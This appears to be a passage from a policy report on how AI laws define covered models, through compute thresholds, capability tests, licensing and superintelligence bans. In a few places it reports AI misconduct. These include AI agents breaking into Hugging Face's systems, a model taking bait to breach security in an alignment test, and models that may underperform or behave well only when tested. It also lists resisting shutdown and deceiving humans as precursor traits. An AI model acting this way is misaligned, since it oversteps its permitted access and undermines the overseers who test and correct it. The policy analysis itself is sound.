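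The estimates differ partly because some studies measure progress in recognising images and others in predicting text, and because they cover different years. Researchers also disagree about whether better training data, or improvements made after the main training run, count as algorithmic progress.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, noted in autumn 2024 that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release (*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional). Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, against an estimated 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. This implies an efficiency gain of about 9x a year, well above the other estimates. It probably overstates general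 progress, because a small model can match a large one on a few popular benchmarks while being worse at much else. But if a law targets one dangerous skill, the relevant rate is the one for that skill, which could be higher or lower than the average.

The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, while the compute used for the largest models rises about fourfold a year, so keeping a threshold current can mean lowering it or raising it. Suppose legislators set a threshold at 10^26. If they meant it to mark a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the compute needed for that ability fell threefold a year, they would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If they meant it to pick out the most advanced models of the day, they would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^27 over the same period, which is 144 times the lower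 figure.

The EU has chosen to follow the frontier, and the European Commission does not treat high impact capabilities as a fixed level. That choice suits a regulator with limited staff, but it is harder to justify if the danger comes from a fixed capability, because a model that was dangerous two years ago does not become harmless when a better one appears.

Compute can also be a poor guide to which models are most advanced. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. Epoch said OpenAI had focused on improving a smaller model after its main training run, because that brought larger gains at the time. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary. It would make no legal difference if both models were above a threshold, but a threshold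 between them would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

### Compute used after training

Running a finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about 10^16, a hundred times as many. The longer reasoning can make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

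Ball thought this had already weakened SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He thought the bill would probably not have covered o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 as its first models with this kind of extended reasoning.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice treat inference. None of them attaches a duty to inference compute. The sample is small, and only the EU Act is binding law today. The comparison includes no American state law, but California's threshold doesn't count inference either.

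Inference does not count toward the EU's training compute threshold, but it can affect how the European Commission treats a model that has crossed it. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing those risks for as long as the model is in use. When a provider argues that its model should not count as one of the most advanced, the Commission strongly advises it to describe the tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once.

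A second threshold for inference would be difficult to design. Counting a model's total inference compute would mostly measure popularity. A chatbot that gives a billion short answers a day, at 10^14 operations each, uses 10^23 operations a day even if every question is about recipes. Counting the compute behind each answer would come closer to measuring capability, but someone would have to monitor individual requests, which Ansari points out intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. A model's training compute also stays fixed until somebody trains it further, whereas customers can change the inference compute from one question to the next.

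### How many models will cross the lines

Cheaper computing and larger budgets will push many more models over the existing thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Their forecast for the end of 2028 is:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
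| 10^25 operations | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They first projected how much compute the world would devote to AI. One published analysis implied growth of 3.4x a year, while their own data on past models implied 6.3x. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily, which gave about 4.1x. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent to train models for release in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, research experiments and other uses.

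The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90 per cent of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and Kumar and Manning assumed that later years would be similar. They varied the largest model's share from 5 to 50 per cent, because a smaller share leaves room for more models of similar size. Their simulation then drew models at random until it had used up the compute available for each size range.

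The intervals are wide, and they don't capture all of the uncertainty. The method relies on trends from 2017 to 2023, and Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their weights for the two growth rates are subjective. Their data also cover only "notable" models, such as widely cited, expensive or heavily used ones, so the medians are probably too low. That bias is smaller for models near the frontier.

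The number of models the law will cover may differ from the forecast. The EU Act doesn't apply to a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and some of the image and video generators in the data may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

Even so, given the forecast, 10^25 will probably stop singling out a handful of exceptional models. By the median estimate, the number of models above the EU threshold grows more than fivefold in under four years, and the number above California's grows fortyfold. A state agency could probably handle 81 published safety frameworks, especially since one company may cover several models in a single document. An authority that had to test and license 81 models would need a much larger staff.

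### Ball's and Cohere's objections, and the case for updating

Ball made his main argument against thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in spring 2024. Compute is a cost, so AI developers would try to use less of it even if no law existed, and a threshold gives them one more reason. He contrasts this with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as their capital grows. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross a regulatory threshold despite the stricter rules. If AI researchers found ten separate improvements in a year that each cut compute by 10 per cent, the savings would compound to about 65 per cent, close to the 3x rate in the table.

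The strength of this extra incentive depends on the obligation. A company that spends $70 million on a training run already has a strong reason to economise. Having to publish a safety framework adds little to that reason, but a licence requirement that could delay the model by a year would add much more.

Ball then says legislators face a dilemma over whether to raise the threshold. If they keep raising it to follow the frontier, the law covers only the largest companies, which he thinks already take safety seriously and test their models thoroughly. It misses smaller companies, which soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If legislators leave the threshold where it is, the law eventually covers much of the industry.

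The efficiency estimates support the first half of this dilemma, and Kumar and Manning's forecast broadly supports the second. But a law that covers only the largest companies can still be useful, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when a competitor gets ahead, as it could a voluntary testing programme. California's revenue test also weakens the second half, because a start-up that crosses 10^26 in 2028 would escape most of the duties. The EU has no such revenue test for systemic risk, so the objection is stronger there.

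Cohere argues more broadly that compute doesn't track capability closely enough, and that capability doesn't track risk. On capability, it notes that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the laws count operations, not parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. Still, the small Llama performed better with about a fifth of the compute, and Meta released it only about seven months after Falcon.

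Cohere compares using a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it runs through a refrigerator or a loose live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can make the same mistake as one that summarises hospital notes, with very different consequences. This is a good argument against using compute as the only test in AI law, but a weaker one against a threshold that is meant for a few extreme risks and leaves hospitals and archives to other rules.

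Cohere also argues that compute thresholds may be unfair to multilingual models. A model that works in many languages needs extra compute for each one, so it may cross a threshold that an equally capable English-only model stays below.

Cohere also objected in July 2024 that few existing models were known to reach the thresholds, so the laws might overlook present harms. That complaint is now outdated, because nine months later Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above the EU's threshold. Ball had worried about the opposite problem. Together, the two criticisms show that any fixed number is likely to look right only briefly.

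Both critics see some use for thresholds. Ball would keep reporting requirements at the frontier, and he calls thresholds a reasonable approximation for the models the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years. Cohere accepts that thresholds have some merit and asks for a common standard for counting operations and for thresholds that change as models improve. The Commission's guidelines supplied much of that counting standard a year later, although they leave gaps.

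Defenders of thresholds reply that an imperfect filter is acceptable as long as someone corrects it. The European Commission takes this view of its own threshold for general-purpose models. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present, and says it may change this approach as technology and the market evolve.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed setting that line at 10^22 operations, then raised it tenfold within about three months. It did so after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects that the Act was not meant to cover. The new figure is still rough. Among the eight small models the Commission examined, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23, while one with 600 million exceeds it because its developer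 trained it on far more text.

The Commission could make that change quickly because it was revising its own draft guidance. The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold and, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for adjusting it automatically, so each change needs a new decision. The threshold did not change in the first two years after the EU adopted the Act. At the rates above, the largest training runs would have grown about sixteenfold in that time, while the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen to a ninth of its earlier level.

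California's procedure, which requires a new vote of the Legislature, is even slower. The technology department's first recommendation is due about 15 months after SB 53 became law. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, it will by then be about a quarter of what it was when the governor signed the bill.

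## Capability thresholds and licensing

A law that covered models by what they can do would not go out of date each time somebody found a way to train them with less compute. Legislators worried about biological weapons, for example, could cover every model that can help make them, whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. In the framework for legislation it published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

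### What a capability threshold has to specify

Before "can help someone make a biological weapon" can serve as a legal test, drafters have to specify which ability they mean. A model may be able to save a trained virologist a month of work long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process.

A capability threshold needs a test. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory methods or supervised work on a harmless microbe. A model may answer the questions well but still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. A capability threshold therefore relies on a proxy, as a compute threshold does, though usually a closer one.

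A test's result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. They can give the model one attempt or a hundred, let it use software tools or not, and leave its safety training in place or remove it. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 2 per cent, that is 18 per cent for ten attempts and 87 per cent for a hundred. If the law doesn't specify how much effort testers must make, a developer can, within limits, choose its own result.

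A small number of tests may not show whether a model falls below a statute's pass mark. If a statute covers any model that succeeds at more than 10 per cent of a certain kind of attack, and a tester tries 20 such attacks, a model that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate of almost 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. The tester would need about 30 failures in a row to bring that limit below 10 per cent.

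Finally, the results will often be unclear. The law can let the developer, an agency or a court decide what happens then, but it also has to specify which party the decision goes against if the doubt remains.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI went through most of these steps in public in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. It grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks of every severity. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

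OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, based on tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion. It had not concluded that Astra had the ability, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also monitored the model for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

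Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

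Experts also had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran its commands on the computer itself after the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not clearly meet the definition. OpenAI set no number for "many" systems, and the evidence it described came mainly from browsers and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that this was not "many", or that experts had already intervened by choosing the target. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole. A company can apply its own policy that way, but lawyers would contest each of the same words in a statute.

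OpenAI's results also show why a statute has to say which version of a model to test. The results are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives approved security users, not for the default product. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of only the default product would largely have measured its refusals, which someone who stole the model might be able to remove.

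OpenAI also decided for itself how to act on the finding. It judged its safeguards good enough, limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, repeated that Astra met the threshold. If a law had banned the deployment of Critical models, OpenAI could not have legally released Astra after making that finding.

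### Giving notice, and trusting the test

A statute could apply only to models that have reached the Critical level, or also to models whose developers cannot rule that out. For Astra, the choice would have changed the start of the obligation by 25 days, but it could matter far more for other models. A single working attack proves that a model has an ability, but a developer may never be able to rule the ability out completely, because failed attacks always leave some doubt. The broader wording would therefore cover many harmless models unless the law also said how much doubt was acceptable. But it would give developers a reason to test thoroughly, because only good evidence could free them from the duty. Under the narrower wording, a developer that tested less thoroughly would be less likely to find anything that triggered the law.

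A compute threshold gives a developer notice before training, which neither wording does. OpenAI's doubts arose after it had trained Astra and its staff were already using it, so any duty to protect the training would have come too late.

One remedy is to attach the early duties to a lower capability level. OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below Critical. A law could require a developer with a High model to have Critical-level security ready before training the successor. OpenAI did something similar for biology in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards while its models were still approaching the High level. This remedy works only if models don't skip a level. A legislature could also combine the two triggers, using compute as the initial filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, and capability tests to decide the safeguards.

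Tests can also fail if a model can tell when it is being tested. It might deliberately underperform on a dangerous task, which would spoil a capability test, or behave better than usual, which would spoil a test of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then ran an alignment test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding security systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI considers Astra its most aligned model to date, and it may be right, but a model that recognised the bait would have produced the same score.

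Tests also change. By 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions, according to the change log in Astra's system card, the document describing its safety tests (OpenAI, 2026). Revising weak tests is good practice, but a regulator that had approved Astra on release day would have relied on the old versions.

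A model may be able to hide an ability during tests, so a finding that it falls short of Critical could be wrong. The finding that Astra had reached Critical doesn't have this problem, because a model can't fake a working attack. Licensing depends largely on findings that a model falls short, since a regulator approves a model when the tests reveal nothing bad enough to stop it.

### From licences to compulsory testing

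Proposals to license advanced AI became prominent in Washington in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that May that he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He preferred a threshold based on capability to one based on compute, but said capability was harder to define accurately.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities that pose a severe threat to public safety. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of systems for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. None of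 these proposals set a specific capability threshold.

Amodei (2023) of Anthropic urged senators in July of that year to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. That advice favours capability thresholds over fixed compute numbers, but it requires legislators to regulate abilities that no model has yet.

Two years later, in September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a milder bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days and would forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. Developers would also have to hand over materials on request, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights, or parameters.

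S. 2938 would make inspection compulsory, but a model wouldn't have to pass. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could deploy the model the next day even if the report was alarming. The bill therefore wouldn't create a licence in the strict sense, although developers would have to deal with the government before selling a model.

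The bill's loose definitions do little harm because they only describe what to study, and no model can fail. For example, the bill tells the department to look for "loss-of-control" scenarios, which include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in English after a user has asked for French. If the same definition were grounds for refusing a licence, an official could block almost any model.

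The wording leaves other hard cases. "Deploy" means giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The company would still have to take part in the testing, because the bill covers companies once they take steps to start a training run. The bill also defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run models as well as to train them, but counts only the power with which a developer "trained" the system. A court would probably exclude computing power used to run models, but the drafters could have avoided the question with clearer wording.

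Breaking either duty would cost a company at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is 73 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but much larger companies might accept the cost.

Under the bill, the programme would help determine whether licensing is needed. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, and then update that plan every year. It could also propose a new definition of the covered systems, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

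### Amodei's outline of November 2026

In June 2026, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and called for the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company changed its position because it thinks AI is advancing too fast for transparency laws alone to be enough.

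The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much narrower. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" in a Bloomberg story that The Business Times ran as *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

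*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five elements that Amodei thinks a federal law should contain at a minimum. He still rejects a pause because he believes developers can build AI safely, its benefits are large, and authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants to slow development during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

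The first element is a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, in addition to the assessment before release. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would let the government block commercial releases, internal use and even training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, but only through a well-defined administrative process. The third is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei models this on how governments supervise banks.

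The table compares the outline with the two earlier bills.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who would decide | Does the power reach training and internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (2025) | When the developer does not take part in testing | The statute itself, with fines | Developers must take part from the start of training, but the ban covers only deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | It covers use as well as release |
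| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Unacceptable risk, or capability above a set level without matching safeguards | An agency, through a defined process | Yes |

The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

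The table shows how the wait would affect the number of model generations per year. It assumes that each model needs a fixed number of days to build its successor once the company may use it, and that no other work goes on in the meantime.

| Days needed to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

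The wait has a modest effect while development is slow and a large one if AI makes development very fast. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. But it limits how often a new generation of models can arrive, not how much better each one is. A company could also keep working with its older models during the wait, or release several small improvements, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Safety work would probably be exempt, and that exemption would be hard to police because the same research can make a model both safer and more capable.

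The fifth element would control the pace of the whole industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A qualified agency would set the levels and block any model that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety and security. He names CAISSI, a government AI safety body, as a candidate. He proposes no values, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes, so the agency would have to settle every part of the threshold, including which ability to test and what score would cross it.

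A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would also be a capability threshold, and it would be particularly hard to test because people would have to measure abilities greater than their own.

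### The argument for prior approval

A licence requires an agency to approve a model before it goes on the market, while a power to block allows the release unless the agency forbids it. The outline mostly describes a power to block, but its fifth element comes close to a licence for the most capable models. Either way, the case for letting a government stop a model before it harms anyone depends on four premises.

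A later fine or lawsuit cannot undo some harms, such as the release of a pandemic virus with a model's help, and the damages might exceed everything the developer owns. Amodei would keep ordinary liability for harm caused by negligence, but he doesn't think it is enough.

Opponents can reply that many releases are reversible. Most leading American models run on their developers' computers, so a company can withdraw them. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export restrictions and restored it on 1 July. But a company cannot recall weights that anyone can download or that a thief has copied. Withdrawal also comes too late if the danger arises before release, for example if a model escapes during internal testing. The premise therefore holds for a few extreme risks, where it supports controls on training and internal use as well as on sales.

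OpenAI's work on Astra shows that tests can sometimes find the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, deny that anyone can do this reliably. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports their warning that companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The regulator would block four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones. It would approve about 86, one of them dangerous. An approved model would be roughly a quarter as likely to be dangerous as an untested one. But if approval made people less careful with a dangerous model that could cause a catastrophe, it could do more harm than good. Westover and Sheffield's objection is strongest for models far beyond any that testers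 have experience with, where nobody knows even roughly what share of the dangerous ones a test would catch.

Licensing assumes that the agency is competent. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei thinks a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That is somewhat unfair, since Amodei's defined administrative process is meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. But a fair process does not give an agency expertise. OpenAI needed specialists and privileged access to judge Astra, and a regulator would need both.

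Amodei proposes licensing outside testers and putting evaluators inside the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both but doubts they will have enough power. He writes that companies that promised employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also expects companies to game the risk assessments if they choose to, and complains that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own use.

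Evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic's October draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still go easy on a client. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, claims that nearly everyone qualified to do this work is connected to Anthropic or its funders. That is an overstatement, but in a small field many experts will have worked for the companies they inspect, or will hope to. A government could remove the most direct conflict of interest by paying evaluators from a common levy and assigning them to companies itself.

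Prior approval makes sense for catastrophes but is hard to justify for ordinary accidents. If a model has probability p of being dangerous, a review has probability q of preventing the harm, and the harm would cost H, then the expected benefit of the review is p × q × H. With p at 1 per cent, q at one half and H at $1 billion, that is $5 million. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $82 million in 60 days, so if a 60-day delay cost it even a tenth of that, the review would cost more than its expected benefit. With H at $1 trillion, the expected benefit would be $5 billion. These probabilities are invented, but they matter less than the size of the harm.

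Besides costing a company money, delay may make patients wait longer for treatments and let a rival country catch up. Amodei has acknowledged that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single 90-day delay could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. Hot Air argues that the lead is even smaller, citing one index that puts a Chinese model released in November 0.6 points behind Astra.

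Amodei would protect America's lead by tightening export controls on chips, cutting off China's remote access to data centres and improving security against theft. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn by copying American models and stealing American methods, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That is plausible while Chinese companies depend on copying, but less so as they catch up.

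### Whom approval would protect

Critics also object that licensing would protect the leading companies. Le Pogam argues that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledged that his support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), responding to that essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow.

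Amodei replies that his proposals apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. One critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this, because Anthropic's sample legislation sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what he says today's leading models need. That threshold is low, but Anthropic's June framework covers only companies that also have high revenue or research spending, so a small company that crossed 10^25 would have no obligations under it.

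Waiting for approval could still hurt newcomers more than incumbents. A company that raised billions of dollars to train its first frontier model would have no product to sell during a 90-day review, while its established rivals could keep selling models that the agency had already approved. A legislature could reduce this advantage by setting deadlines for decisions or by having the agency review first-time applicants sooner, although a rushed review is more likely to miss something.

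Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, fears that Anthropic will quietly oppose the rules it asks for, whereas Karpf and Le Pogam fear that it will get them. Bullock likes the essay but points out that the one federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block models. He suspects that the company really wants as little oversight as possible. He says an easy test would be to draft the strong bill that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

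Other critics think the outline is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said the proposed waiting periods would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. He thought nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The generation counts above partly support him, since even a 90-day wait would allow more than three new generations a year if each took ten days to build.

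Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejected merely slowing down. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations. If no test can show that a superintelligent model is safe, even a competent agency would have no sound basis for approving one. Amodei believes that developers can build such systems safely and promises to stop if he ever concludes otherwise. Casar would not leave that decision to a company or a licensing agency, but his bill still has to define which systems are too powerful to control.

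## Bans defined by what an AI can do

Others had called for a ban on superintelligence before Sanders and Casar. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They said the ban should stay in place at least until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

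The prohibition is strictly a pause, since it could end. Its two conditions suit a petition, but a statute would have to specify who decides when they are met. It is unclear whether agreement among 70 per cent of AI researchers would count as a consensus, and many of them work for the companies that want to go ahead with development. Public support could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. The scientific condition may also be impossible to meet. Researchers usually agree that something is safe after they have tested it, but nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence to test, so they would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems.

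Bills in both the United States and Britain then sought a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The American bill, Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), has nothing equivalent to the Statement's two conditions. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) points out that Congress would have to pass another law to undo the ban.

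### Two tests for superintelligence

The bill treats an AI system as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The performance test compares the system's abilities with those of humans, and the disempowerment test is based on whether the system could destroy or disempower humanity.

The sponsors have sometimes described these tests in different words. They announced the bill on 3 September with a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. When they introduced it three weeks later, they issued a new release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The table adds two news reports on the bill itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders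 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) is an Associated Press story based on an advance copy, and the other report is from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

| Account | Performance test | Disempowerment test |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, early September | Can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" |
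| Sponsors' release, 3 September | Can "surpass human intelligence" | Has "the capacity to overthrow human governments" |
| Sponsors' release, 23 September | "Exceeds" human performance across "most domains" | Can "destroy or disempower humanity" |
| Los Angeles Times | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| The Standard | Surpasses humans across most fields | Can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity |

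The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters because a system exactly as good as people meets only the earlier wording. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the summary's wording would have covered a product already on sale, while the later wording might not have. "Most domains" is also stricter than "a broad range". If human thought were divided into 100 domains, 30 could be a broad range, but "most" would require at least 51.

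The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" these abilities. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* repeated the phrase, but the later accounts in the table omit it. The phrase would have closed an obvious gap, because assessors would have considered what a model could do with its safety training removed.

"Easily" is hard to define, though. A modification that takes a week and $50,000 is easy for a company but fairly difficult for a hobbyist. What counts as easy also changes over time, because researchers keep finding cheaper ways to improve finished models. A model that was legal at release could become illegal two years later, even if nobody had modified it.

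Casar offered another definition of superintelligence in a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, describing it as AI so powerful that humans can no longer control it or turn it off. This is probably closer to what worries most people, but it tests for loss of control rather than intelligence. It would exclude a brilliant system that always shut down on command, but might include a fairly stupid program that kept copying itself across the internet.

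### Precursor traits and penalties

The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one to fall under the ban. Reason's account, together with Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and a law firm's review, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), mentions these abilities:

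- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting into secured computer systems without authorisation
- continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

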